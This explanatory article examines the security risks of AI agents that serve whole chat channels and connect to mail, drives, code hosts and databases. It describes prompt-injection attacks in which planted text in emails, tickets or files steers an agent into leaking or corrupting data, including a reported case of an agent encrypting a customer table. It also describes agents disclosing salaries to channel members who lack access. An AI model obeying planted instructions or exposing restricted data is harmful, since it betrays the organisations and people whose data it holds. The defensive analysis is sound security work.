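# Shared sessions and cross-service automation in AI agents: what each added connection exposes

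## What are shared sessions and cross-service automation?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by repeatedly calling tools, such as a search or a database query, and reading the results. Most early agents worked for one person at a time, with that person's files and accounts. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began selling agents that work in a company's chat channels and take instructions from anyone there. A *shared session* is a single ongoing conversation with such an agent, in which several people can give instructions or read the results.

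These agents usually also have standing access to other software, such as mail, documents, code and business databases. *Cross-service automation* is work in which an agent reads from one service and acts in another, on request, on a schedule or when an event occurs. TechRadar's *'Bringing Claude Tag into Slack is about making AI multiplayer'* describes a simple case in which a Gmail connection monitors incoming mail and the agent alerts people in Slack, a workplace chat program. A *connection* is the agent's access to one outside service, consisting of a tool and the credential that opens it. Vendors also call it a connector or app. An agent's *reach* is everything it can read, change or send with its connections, which security writers often call the blast radius.

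Each person who joins a shared session can give the agent instructions and read its answers. Each new connection gives the agent more to read, and often more to change or send. Both enlarge the *attack surface*, meaning all the places where an attacker can put something into a system or take something out.

### From personal assistants to shared agents

OpenAI announced workspace agents on 22 April 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026), a team builds an agent once, gives it tools and instructions, and uses it together in ChatGPT or Slack. The agents run in the cloud on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so they keep working when users are away. OpenAI's accounting team uses one to prepare parts of the month-end close. Another agent answers employees' questions in Slack channels and files a ticket when it finds a new problem.

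The product began as a research preview and became generally available on 22 May, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*. On 29 September OpenAI added a second way to use ChatGPT in the same channels: @ChatGPT, an assistant for Slack and Microsoft Teams that an administrator configures and connects to company tools. It also introduced team tasks that day, which are recurring jobs that authorised colleagues maintain together. OpenAI has changed its plans for its older custom GPTs, chatbots that customers set up for particular jobs. In April it said it would soon make it easy to turn them into workspace agents, but by September it was offering a way to move them to plugins instead.

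Anthropic launched Claude Tag in Slack on 23 June 2026. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic launches Claude Tag in Slack with plans for wider rollout* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the launch as part of the competition between AI companies for business customers. Claude Tag is still in public beta, for customers on the Team and Enterprise plans. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) calls the design "multiplayer": everyone in a channel works with the same Claude, and anyone can pick up a task where the last person left it. In the company's previous Slack app, according to Anthropic's glossary, each user linked a personal Claude account, every request started a fresh session, and the app remembered nothing. Claude Tag acts under an identity that belongs to the organisation, keeps one lasting session per thread, shares a memory across the team and can run tasks by itself.

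The people in the channel benefit mostly because they don't have to collect the material first, connect their own accounts, or explain the background again to a colleague's separate assistant. Todorova (2026), in *How Anthropic employees use Claude Tag*, gives times for several cases inside Anthropic. A product marketer tagged Claude into a thread of more than 15 messages and had a two-page draft in about two minutes, then a document ready for review after 45 minutes and four versions. A colleague in product strategy wanted the name of everyone who had requested an upcoming feature on a customer's behalf and got a list covering roughly 24 accounts in about 26 minutes. Legal review of each marketing text fell from a day or longer to 30 minutes.

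A vendor picked these cases, and Todorova notes that they reflect individual experiences with specific tasks, so they are better evidence of what can happen than of what usually does. In one case, Claude reduced about 120 raw findings to 23 open and 14 resolved product problems, but it came up with 15 more when the employee asked it to check its work.

Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) claims that "Each connected system makes every other one more useful," because Claude can combine a Slack thread, a document, a ticket and a warehouse query into an answer that none of those tools could give alone. Anthropic bases this on experience in its own offices, not on measurement, but it is plausible, since an invoice in a mailbox answers more questions when it can be compared with the ledger. Anthropic reports that the teams getting the most from Claude grant generous access from the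 start, but it recommends beginning with a baseline in a few channels and extending it one grant at a time. The access that makes combined answers possible is also available to an agent that is mistaken or hijacked.

### A channel with four people and four connections

The running example is a company channel with a finance director, an analyst, an engineer and an outside contractor. The agent in the channel is connected to a shared drive and to a mailbox that receives mail from outside the company. It can also use the company's code host, the service that stores its software, where some repositories are public and others private. Finally, it is connected to a data warehouse, a large database of business records, which it can query but not alter.

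These four people's own accounts give them very different access. The director can read salary files that the analyst cannot. The engineer can change private code, but the contractor can open hardly any of it. In the channel, they all talk to the same agent and read the same replies.

### One request, from message to answer

Suppose the analyst asks the agent to compare last month's cloud invoices, which arrive in the mailbox, with the spending recorded in the warehouse. In Claude Tag, a request of this size gets its own session in a thread under the analyst's message. It also gets a sandbox, an isolated temporary computer in the cloud where the agent can run code and store working files.

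From then on, others in the channel can also direct the analyst's task. In a walkthrough published by Anthropic, one employee asks Claude at 9:02 how a launch is going. At 9:06 a colleague replies in the thread, without tagging Claude again, that the vendor quotes should be included too, and the status Claude posts at 9:08 covers both requests. So in the example channel, the engineer can write "leave out the test servers", and the agent will apply that to the analyst's comparison.

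A model can use only what it absorbed in training and the text in its *context window*, the limited stretch of text it can take into account at one time. Before the model can act, the software around it fills this window with standing instructions from the vendor and the administrator, descriptions of the available tools, messages from the channel and any saved notes. As the work proceeds, the software adds whatever the tools return.

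When someone tags Claude partway into an existing thread, Claude receives only some of the messages, which can mislead it. Todorova's marketer had a similar problem when a truncated thread skewed the framing of her document, and she pasted in the rest once she noticed. If a participant deletes a reply in Slack, Claude keeps the version it already read, and if a participant edits a message, Claude receives a note with both the old and the new wording, so a person who wants to withdraw an instruction has to post another message saying so.

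A language model produces only text, so to search a mailbox for last month's invoices, it writes a *tool call*, a short structured text containing the name of a tool and the values to pass to it. A program outside the model carries out the call and puts the result into the context window. The model reads the result and writes the next call, perhaps a query to the warehouse.

Many of these tools follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. A service that supports MCP lists its tools in a common format, so the same agent software can work with a mailbox, a drive and a code host without special code for each. Anthropic's *Connect your tools to unlock a smarter, more capable AI companion* compares a connection to a key for a locked door. How much the agent can access through a connection depends on the credential.

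That credential is often a *token*, which lets software use an account without its password and within stated permissions. OAuth is the usual standard for issuing tokens. The software sends the account holder to the service's own login page to approve a list of permissions, and the service then gives the software a token that carries only those permissions. Each permission on the list is a *scope*. Reading mail and sending mail can be separate scopes. When OpenAI gave ChatGPT new abilities in Slack in June 2026, such as joining channels and uploading files, it told customers that some of them might need additional scopes. In the example, the warehouse credential permits only queries, so the agent can't use it to alter the records, but the credential doesn't limit where the agent sends the figures it reads.

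The token has to be tied to an account. A *service account* belongs to software rather than a person. Anthropic tells administrators to create one for Claude in each service instead of connecting their own login, because every member of the channels where the connection applies can access whatever the account can reach. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* makes the same recommendation, with a similar warning about personal accounts.

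Claude Tag keeps these credentials away from the model. According to Anthropic, when a request leaves the sandbox for one of the organisation's systems, a checkpoint called Agent Proxy checks it against the administrator's rules and only then attaches the credential. The sandbox never receives the key either, so an attacker who takes control of the model has no key to copy. For some systems, the credential is a signed token that Anthropic issues for ten minutes and that names the organisation, the agent and the destination. But the proxy checks a request's destination and type, so a foolish or malicious query to a permitted database gets the same valid credential as a sensible one.

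When the figures come back, the model writes its comparison and the agent posts it in the thread. The post's *audience* is everyone who can read it, which includes the director, the engineer and the contractor as well as the analyst who asked.

A few minutes later, Claude Tag discards the sandbox but keeps a transcript so that the next reply can resume the work. Memory and routines can outlast the thread. *Memory* consists of notes an agent saves and reads again in later sessions, and *routines* are tasks it runs by itself on a schedule or when an event occurs.

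### Several people, one "user"

Slack records which account posted each message, but the model receives a much less reliable record of who wrote what. Chat models receive text in blocks, each labeled with a role. The system role is for the operator's standing instructions, the user role is for the person, and the assistant role is for the model's own replies. There is usually only one user role, even when several people are talking.

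In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on tasks with several users. The interfaces they evaluated had no separate roles for different end users, so the researchers had to put everyone's words into the single user role and mark the speakers inside the text. They tried three kinds of marker, all of which the model receives as text in the same block: a phrase stating that a person says something, a name followed by a colon, and XML tags.

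Yang and colleagues trace the habit to training. The example conversations used in training usually have one user each, and training on human preferences typically reduces the quality of a reply to one score. A single score can't show that an answer pleased the analyst but also exposed something the director wanted kept private. In their terms, the model has learned to serve one *principal*, a person or organisation whose instructions an agent should follow. The example channel has several principals of unequal rank, and it is not obvious that the contractor should count as one for every purpose.

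The model has to infer who wrote what from the text alone. The label in front of the director's message is text, and so is a sentence in an invoice that claims to come from the director. Software outside the model can look up which account posted each message. A rule such as "only the director may ask about salaries" is therefore more reliable when that software enforces it than when it is a line in the agent's instructions, where it depends on the model attributing every sentence correctly.

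### Borrowed authority and planted instructions

Programs that act for people with unequal rights caused trouble long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form, on a commercial computer that many customers shared. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the billing records were in the same directory. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

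A *confused deputy* is a program that, like Hardy's compiler, uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. A shared agent does this routinely. Anthropic acknowledges that in Claude Tag, a channel member who cannot open a repository can have Claude read it if the channel's settings give Claude access, and calls this arrangement unusual but necessary for agents that work with a whole team. The arrangement works as intended if the administrator meant everyone in the channel to have that access. A problem arises when the administrator connects the warehouse for the director and the analyst, and someone later invites the contractor, who then gets the same access through Claude.

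An attacker outside the channel can still try to steer the agent through *prompt injection*, which is text planted in material an agent reads and written so that the agent obeys it as an instruction. It can work because instructions and data both reach the model as text in one context window, and the model has to tell them apart. Kai Greshake, Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not What You've Signed Up For* that an attacker could steer applications built on language models this way through content the applications retrieved, without typing into the chat. OpenAI's announcement of workspace agents mentions built-in safeguards against such content but gives no success rate for them.

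In the example channel, the mailbox is the easiest way in because anyone can send mail to it. When the analyst asks for last month's invoices, the search may also return a stranger's message with an instruction hidden in it. If the agent follows the instruction, it becomes a confused deputy, making tool calls for the stranger with the company's valid credentials. A participant can also plant text. In *cross-user poisoning*, one person's message changes what a shared agent later does for another, and that message may look like an ordinary contribution to the thread.

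## How much does each added connection extend what an agent can reach?

Even if an agent obeys a stranger's email, the stranger can steal data only if the agent can reach data worth stealing and has a way to send it out. The agent's other connections can provide both. A connection is a *source* if outsiders can write text into it that the agent reads, a *store* if it gives the agent private data, and an *exit* if the agent can use it to put text where outsiders can read it. In the example channel, the mailbox is a source because anyone can write to it and a store because it holds confidential correspondence. It is also an exit if the agent is allowed to send mail as well as read it. The data warehouse is only a store.

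### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that an agent is open to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. Without untrusted content, an outsider can't instruct the agent. Without private data, the agent has nothing confidential to send, and without external communication, the data stays inside the company.

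The roles often come from different products. PromptArmor's *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications* gives the example of a company that connects its agent to Confluence, where it keeps internal articles, and to Zendesk, where it answers customers' support tickets. A customer could plant an instruction in a ticket, and the agent could follow it by copying an internal article into its reply. Neither connection alone would allow that leak. Willison objects to MCP because it encourages people to make such combinations themselves, and a vendor that can fix a leak in its own product has no control over them.

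Exits, the tools that can send data out of an agent, are easy to overlook. Willison counts any tool as an exit if it can make a web request, load an image or show the user a link to click, because the web address can carry stolen text. PromptArmor adds search and lookup tools, because whoever runs the service can read the queries in its logs. So a tool that its vendor labels "read-only" may still be an exit.

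The trifecta describes theft by outsiders. It doesn't cover a participant in the channel who types an instruction directly, or an agent that discloses a secret by mistake without being instructed to. Even when all three roles are present, an attack can fail if the model ignores the planted text.

### Counting routes in the example channel

A route for theft consists of one source, one store and one exit, and a single connection may fill more than one of these places. The number of possible routes is therefore:

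routes = sources × stores × exits

Suppose the agent can read and write in drive folders that the company shares with outside partners, and that anyone can post in the company's public repositories, where the agent's comments are also public. The drive and the code host then play all three roles, like the mailbox. The count below excludes the thread itself, although the contractor can read it and write in it.

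| Connection added | Sources | Stores | Exits | Possible routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shared drive | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Code host | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| Read-only data warehouse | 3 | 4 | 3 | 36 |

The drive adds 7 routes and the code host adds 19. If an agent already has *n* connections that play all three roles, another one like them adds 3*n*² + 3*n* + 1 routes. The warehouse adds only 9, one for each pairing of the three sources with the three exits. If the company had connected the warehouse directly after the mailbox, the warehouse would have added only one route. An administrator who reviews each new connection separately will miss how many routes it adds, because the number depends on what the agent already has.

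The count should also include the agent's built-in functions. PromptArmor points out that web browsing can be both a source and an exit even when no services are connected. Turning it on in the example channel would raise the total from 36 to 64 (4 × 4 × 4).

Having 36 possible routes does not make a theft 36 times as likely as having one. The routes overlap heavily. A single email that takes control of the agent opens 12 of them at once, because the agent can then choose among four stores and three exits. An attacker who already has one dependable exit also gains little from a second. The count also gives a folder of lunch menus the same weight as the salary files. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) criticizes security tests that record only whether an attack succeeded for a similar reason, since a yes or no can't distinguish an irreversible deletion from a leak.

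### The odds that one source carries an instruction the agent obeys

Likelihood needs a different calculation. Let *p* be the chance that a given source, over a month for instance, carries a planted instruction that the agent obeys. If *p* is the same for every source and the sources are independent, the chance that none of *n* sources does so is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one does is:

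1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

At *p* = 1%, this gives about 9.6% for 10 sources and 39.5% for 50.

Nobody has a good figure for *p* in an ordinary company, because it depends on both the chance that someone plants an instruction and the chance that the agent follows it. Researchers have measured only the second. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition with 272,000 deliberate attacks against 13 models, and the success rate ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. Most mailboxes probably receive few such attacks in a month, so 1% may be too high for a company that isn't being targeted and too low for one that is.

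Repeated attacks on the same model show how the independence assumption fails. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes figures for newer models after 1 and 15 attempts. The last column gives the formula's prediction from the success rate for one attempt.

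| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | about 3% |

All the measured rates are lower than the formula predicts, probably because a model resists some kinds of attack however often the attacker tries and is weak against others. Attacks through different sources in a company can also succeed or fail together. If one attacker plants the same wording in an email and a shared file, the agent will probably obey both or neither. The chance of at least one success is then lower than the formula predicts, but a success is more likely to involve several sources.

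Sources also differ in how dangerous they are. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attack attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. With unequal sources, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*), and one weak source can account for most of the combined risk. For example, adding nine sources at 0.1% each to one at 17.8% would raise the combined risk only to about 18.5%.

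Models are getting harder to hijack. The success rate for a single attempt, *p*, fell from 0.5% with Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.2% with Opus 5, and Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model on an external benchmark for this kind of attack. Schneier still thinks these attacks can't be prevented in general. A lower *p* doesn't change the number of routes, so an attacker who gets through can reach just as much.

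### Reach through services that are not on the list

An administrator's list of connections can understate an agent's reach. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) counts the agent's own credentials, but also tokens that other services delegate to it and services that will act on its behalf.

*SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation in agent systems, describes methods for calculating this wider reach from a graph of permissions. Each point in the graph is an account, service or data set, and an arrow runs from each point to any other it can open or control. The agent's reach is every point it can get to by following the arrows, however many steps that takes.

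Suppose the company in the example has attached a build system to its code host, to test each new version of the code and perhaps install it. For this the build system needs its own credentials, which might cover the production database and the public website. An agent that can change code could then make the build system use credentials the agent has never held. The database adds a store and the website adds an exit, so the number of possible routes rises from 36 to 60 (3 × 5 × 4), although the administrator's list still shows four connections.

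A workflow hub, a service that links other services, can extend an agent's reach even further because it holds a token for every account its users have linked. One connection to a hub may therefore be equivalent to dozens of separate connections. Even an agent with no access to the hub can set off its automations by creating a message or file that triggers them.

### Damage that needs no exit

An attacker who wants to destroy or corrupt data doesn't have to receive anything, so the attack needs only a source and something the agent can change. The example channel has three sources and three connections with write access, so there are nine routes for this attack. The warehouse adds none because it is read-only, but it would add three if the agent could write to it.

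In *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, Park describes a scenario from the security company Trend Micro in which an agent read a support ticket during routine sorting and then encrypted every email address in a customer table with the attacker's key. The agent used only its approved database tools, and the attack didn't require any data to leave the company.

Park also shows that a read-only label can be wrong. A widely used connector for PostgreSQL databases was labeled read-only, but a publicly known flaw in its code let queries bypass the restriction. People had downloaded it more than 100,000 times before it was removed from Docker Hub, a public software library, in early 2026. The warehouse in the example is better protected because the credential sets its limit, not the connector's code.

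Willison (2026) accepts that training has made prompt injection much harder, citing 6,000 attempts that all failed, but still would not deploy an agent where one success could do irreversible damage. Zero successes in 6,000 attempts is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.05% per attempt, and that limit applies only to attackers no better than those who tried.

### What older automation services showed

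Researchers measured some of these problems before language models could use tools. IFTTT, short for "if this, then that", lets people link online services and household devices through rules, which it used to call recipes. Each recipe has one trigger and one action. For example, when a user posts a photo on Instagram, a recipe can save it to Dropbox.

To run the recipes, IFTTT held OAuth tokens for all of its users' linked services. *Decoupled-IFTTT* (Fernandes, Rahmati and colleagues, 2017) examined 24 of these services in depth and found that for 18 of them (75%), the token allowed operations that no IFTTT recipe could use. For example, IFTTT offered no recipe for deleting a file from Google Drive, but anyone who took over the platform could have deleted one with a single request. Users could rarely limit this access, because 122 of the 128 services whose consent screens the paper studied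 made them grant every requested permission or none. The 24 services included 16 that controlled physical devices, chosen for their higher risk, so the 75% may not hold for IFTTT as a whole.

In *Some Recipes Can Do More Than Spoil Your Appetite* (2017), Surbatovich, Aljuraidan and colleagues studied combinations of triggers and actions, labelling each trigger and action by who could learn of it and who could cause it. A recipe was potentially unsafe if it passed private information to a wider group or let a less trusted party control something that only the user should control. Of 19,323 distinct recipes, 49.9% were potentially unsafe, and 37.0% broke these rules under every reading of their labels.

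They also found recipes that trigger other recipes. When a Facebook friend tagged the user in a photo, one recipe added the photo to an album on the user's phone, and another published every new photo in that album on Flickr. Together, the two recipes let a friend publish pictures through the user's account, which neither did alone. Simulated collections of popular and random recipes averaged 0.3 such chains with 20 recipes, 1.7 with 30 and 2.0 with 40.

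The 49.9% figure overstates the danger to actual users. For *How Risky Are Real Users' IFTTT Applets?*, Cobb, Surbatovich and colleagues (2020) collected 732 recipes that 28 people had installed and found that significantly fewer posed a realistic risk than the earlier work had suggested. The earlier researchers had to allow for the possibility that a cloud folder was shared, for instance, even though its owner may have kept it private. A count of an agent's routes can overstate the danger in the same way unless someone checks the actual settings.

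An IFTTT recipe joins the same trigger to the same action every time, so the surplus permissions in IFTTT's tokens mattered mainly if someone took over the platform. An agent chooses which actions to combine as it works. If it can write its own requests to a service, an attacker who plants an instruction can use everything that the token and the administrator's rules allow.

### Measurements of tool combinations

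*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 MCP servers, the programs that offer a service's tools to agents. Running the tools confirmed that 487 could bring in outside text, 406 could read private data and 190 could send data out. Only two tools could do all three, and only two servers offered all three abilities. An attacker in this sample would therefore nearly always need several tools and usually several connections.

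That probably understates the problem for companies. About 30% of the servers required accounts or access tokens that the researchers could not easily get, and business systems often require them too. The common business connectors that PromptArmor reviewed, including mail, calendars, drives, chat, code hosts and customer records, all combine private data, text from outside sources and a way to act.

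Zhao and colleagues then assembled ten chains from popular tools, each with a source, a store and an exit, and ran each chain ten times with a planted instruction and no human approval. Nine chains leaked data at least once. The attack succeeded in 36 of the 100 runs, with between zero and eight successes per chain. The chain that never leaked combined a web scraper, a project board and a tool for naming folders in a music collection. The researchers concluded that a model is less likely to call unrelated tools in sequence. Results also varied by model. On one representative chain, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet resisted every attempt, while DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually complied.

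Tools from the same server can also form dangerous combinations. Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, used a language model and automated checks to look for them in the code of 10,121 MCP servers. In one example, one tool writes files and another runs commands. The second tool blocks dangerous commands but doesn't inspect the files that a command runs, so anyone who can use both tools can bypass the block.

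The search produced 27,123 reports of possible flaws, of which 8,422 involved more than one tool. Most are unconfirmed, so they are weak evidence of how common real flaws are. In a sample of 100 servers, the researchers reproduced 19 of 20 multi-tool reports by hand. When they ran the last tool in each of those 19 chains without the earlier steps, it never had the same effect. This is direct evidence that combining the tools created the danger, though only within single servers.

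If combinations create the danger, an agent with fewer tools available should be harder to exploit. A small pilot in *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) offers some evidence for this. Planted instructions succeeded in 14.8% of 108 runs in the ordinary setup and in none when software offered the agent only about 2.4 tools per task, mainly because the tools the attacker wanted were usually missing. The pilot used one agent and six tasks, and in a separate test a malicious tool's description could get it selected.

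### Are connections the right thing to count?

Counting connections alone can be misleading. An agent with one ordinary mailbox has a route for outside theft, but an agent with ten internal databases has none if it lacks a source and an exit. Permissions also affect the number of routes. If the agent in the example channel could no longer send mail or write to folders that outsiders can open, it would keep all four connections but only 12 of its 36 routes.

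In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) provide experimental support for this objection. They gave five models ordinary office and programming tasks in a test system with eight MCP servers and no attacker. They planted fake credentials in the data and checked whether the agents copied them somewhere the task didn't require. For GPT-5.4, the rate of such copying ranged from 0% to 74.4% depending on the path the data took, although the set of servers stayed the same. On the paper's descriptive measure, path type accounted for 62.2% of the variation and model choice for 32.0%.

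The objection is largely right, and counting roles and permissions is better than counting connections. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, bases a tool's risk on the data it can access, what it can modify and whether it can communicate externally. How sensitive the data is also matters, as does any build system or hub behind the connection.

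The number of connections is still a useful warning sign. Common business connections tend to play several roles unless an administrator restricts them, so more connections usually mean more routes. The work of checking them also grows faster than the number of connections, because the number of tool pairs grows with the square of the number of tools, as Zha and colleagues note. The servers they studied had about nine tools each, which makes 72 ordered pairs. An agent with four such servers has 36 tools and 1,260 ordered pairs, and few administrators will check them all.

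## Whose permissions does a shared agent use?

How much a connection exposes depends on whose account the agent uses. Suppose in the example channel the director can open 500 files on the shared drive, the analyst 120 and the contractor 30. The analyst asks a question, and the agent searches the drive and posts an answer that everyone in the channel can read. It could search with the analyst's account, with the account of the person who built the agent (here the director), or with its own account, which an administrator has given access to 200 files. It could also restrict itself to files that everyone in the channel may open.

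| Permissions the agent uses | Files it can read | Of these, closed to the analyst | Of these, closed to the contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The asker's (the analyst's) | 120 | 0 | at least 90 |
| The builder's (the director's) | 500 | at least 380 | at least 470 |
| The agent's own | 200 | at least 80 | at least 170 |
| Only what every reader may open | at most 30 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns give minimums because the lists may overlap only partly. Even if all 30 of the contractor's files are among the analyst's 120, the contractor can't open the other 90.

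The agent can therefore reveal too much to the person who asks and to people who only read the answer. OAuth doesn't check who reads it. Kolhe (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* that the lack of this check did little harm for two decades because applications showed data to the same person who had authorised them to fetch it.

### The asker's account

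If the agent uses the account of the person asking, each person links an account in advance and the software uses that person's token for their requests. Slack's GitHub app works this way, according to *Understanding Claude Tag's access model in Slack* (2026), an analysis by the security company Tenable. When someone uses the app in a channel, it can read only what that person can read on GitHub. OpenAI offers the same arrangement for agents that people run inside ChatGPT and calls it an "end-user account".

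The company doesn't have to design new permissions, and the analyst can't use the agent to open the director's files. If the analyst loses access to a folder, the agent also loses access when working for the analyst.

The service can also record who was responsible. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the online login standards group OpenID Foundation, recommends tokens that name both the person who delegated authority and the agent using it. Many agents instead act as if they were the user, so the service can't tell the agent's actions from the user's.

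But the token represents one person, and many people may read the answer. If the director asks why the travel budget is overspent, the agent searches 500 files and may quote one that nobody else in the channel can open. South finds that no popular protocol supports agents that work for a group.

### The builder's account

OpenAI's alternative is an "agent-owned account", a connection shared by everyone who uses the agent, so nobody has to sign in during a run. OpenAI recommends using a service account for this, but builders can connect their personal accounts instead. A personal account is convenient because it already has the right files, and the agent can keep using it on a schedule.

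OpenAI's workspace agents have to use shared connections for all their apps when they run in Slack. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) says this is because Slack cannot pause a run while each person signs in. This seems to be a limit of OpenAI's design more than of Slack, because Slack's GitHub app avoids the problem by using accounts that people linked beforehand.

OpenAI warns that when a shared connection uses a personal account, anyone who can use the agent may be able to read data or take actions "as the creator". South gives the example of a chief financial officer who has an agent answer questions in a chat channel. The officer can see salary data, but some members of the channel can't. Because the agent works with the officer's permissions, it may disclose confidential salaries to everyone in the channel.

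In Kolhe's version of the example, a junior analyst asks about the third-quarter compensation budget. The agent opens the executives' salary schedules along with the budget, and everyone in the channel learns what the chief executive earns. The only access check is whether the officer has permission to open those files, which the officer does. Here the officer's account exposes too much both to the analyst who asked and to the colleagues who were only reading.

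OpenAI lets a company decide which employees may publish agents with shared connections, and by default the agent asks for approval before it changes anything in an app. Builders can also add "action constraints", such as a rule that the agent may read only one particular document or send mail only to one domain.

These constraints limit what the agent can request but not what an app returns. In OpenAI's example, a builder forbids the agent to search mail for "confidential", but a permitted search can still return a message containing that word. For the salary files, a list of documents the agent may open would be much safer than a list of words it may not search for.

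### The agent's own account

When Anthropic replaced its earlier Slack app with Claude Tag, it stopped relying on the asker's account in channels and gave the agent its own service accounts.

Anthropic gave two reasons for the change. First, agents increasingly work unattended, running scheduled jobs and reacting to events when the person who made the request may be offline. Second, several people may direct the same work. If three engineers and a product manager are debugging a problem together, Anthropic argues, no single person's permissions would always be the right ones. Anthropic therefore attaches permissions to the channel, and these determine what the agent may do there.

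The argument about absent users is strong, since a task that runs at three in the morning has no user making the request. The argument about groups is weaker, because it shows only that one person's permissions are not enough, and a company could still consider everyone's.

An administrator groups connections and repositories into a bundle and attaches it to all of Slack, one workspace or one channel. A channel gets everything from all three levels. According to Anthropic, if two bundles contain credentials for the same service, Claude uses the one attached most narrowly and doesn't try the other if the service rejects the first. An administrator can therefore replace a powerful warehouse credential with a read-only one in a particular channel. Repository lists add up instead, so a short list on the channel doesn't remove anything that the workspace grants.

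Claude can do the same things through the channel's own connections no matter who asks, and each service logs Claude's actions under Claude's own account. An administrator who revokes the identity ends Claude's access everywhere that identity was used.

The drawback is that people can gain access by joining the channel. A member who can't open a repository can have Claude read it. Anthropic warns that a bundle on a public channel is available to anyone who joins, so access depends on the channel's rules for joining. An administrator can also attach a bundle to every channel whose name begins with "inc-", for incidents, and anyone who can rename a channel can then give it that bundle or take it away.

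The agent's account may also be a person's account. Tenable found in July 2026 that Claude Tag accessed Google Drive and similar services by reusing the login of the administrator who had connected them. If that administrator signed in with a personal account, the company would have the builder's-account problem again, even though the product describes the identity as Claude's.

Anthropic says administrators can match each channel's access to that of its least-privileged member. In the example, the agent could then open only the contractor's 30 files. This works if everyone else in the channel can open those files too, but if the analyst may not see one of them, the agent could still show it to the analyst. The administrator also has to update the channel's access when someone with less access joins. The advice is also in some tension with Anthropic's observation that teams get the most from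 Claude when they grant generous access from the start.

Claude Tag automatically adjusts its access when a channel includes a Slack guest, an account with limited access to the workspace. By default, it doesn't answer in that channel. Administrators can instead choose a setting called "Channel only", which lets Claude keep the connections attached directly to the channel but not those inherited from the workspace or from Slack as a whole. Anthropic also turns off workspace search whenever a guest is present, because the results could include messages that the guest can't open.

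These measures depend on the type of account and don't compare permissions. If the company gave the contractor an ordinary Slack membership, Claude would treat the contractor like an employee. Guests can also use whatever connections remain under "Channel only". On the Enterprise plan, administrators can restrict who may give Claude requests, but the people they exclude can still read its replies.

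### Personal connections in a shared channel

In July 2026, a Claude Tag channel used only the accounts an administrator had attached, and Anthropic limited personal connections to direct messages. *Claude Tag*, a reference page on a personal website, dates the change to September 2026. According to Anthropic, the feature was at first available to a limited number of organisations. It is now on for every organisation on the Team plan, and administrators cannot turn it off, though they can restrict the connectors.

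Anthropic gives the example of someone who asks Claude in a channel to find a free half hour in their calendar. Claude shows that person a private prompt with three choices. "Allow" lets Claude use the person's connections and post results directly unless an automatic check finds something sensitive. "Allow with review" requires Claude to show the person every result before posting it. The person can also refuse. People can save either permission for future requests in every channel.

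The work runs with the asker's permissions in a session only the asker can open, and Claude records it under the asker's name. If a colleague makes a request in the same thread, Claude uses the channel's connections for it. Routines never use personal connections. Claude is designed to treat messages that colleagues send while it works as information about the task, not as instructions, though this depends partly on how well the model distinguishes the two.

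The asker can consent to Claude opening their files, but that doesn't mean everyone in the channel is allowed to read the answer. The automatic check, which Anthropic calls "a screen, not a guarantee", looks for content such as passwords, salaries, medical information and unannounced plans. It doesn't test whether the asker's colleagues in the channel could open the same material themselves, so a restricted document about something else, such as a building's layout, could pass.

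Reviewing every result is safer, and administrators on the Enterprise plan can require it. Review works best for calendars and personal mail, because the person who approves the answer usually has the right to decide who sees it. With a company file, the analyst may read the answer carefully and still not know that the contractor isn't allowed to see it.

In June, Anthropic said that a channel could never become a "side door into someone's private documents", because it involved no personal credentials. This is no longer entirely true, because an employee's private documents can now reach the channel, but only when that employee makes the request and gives permission.

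### Only what the whole audience may see

The *audience rule* lets an agent use only information that everyone who will read the answer may already see. If *P*ᵢ is the set of files that reader *i* may open, then:

usable files = *P*₁ ∩ *P*₂ ∩ … ∩ *P*ₙ

The symbol ∩ means intersection, the items that two sets have in common. An intersection can't be larger than the smallest set involved, so adding a reader never increases the number of usable files and may reduce it. If the director can open 500 files, the analyst 120 and the contractor 30, at most 30 are usable, however many the engineer can open. All 30 are usable only if the other three people can open every one of them. If the contractor's files are in a folder that the analyst can't open, none are usable.

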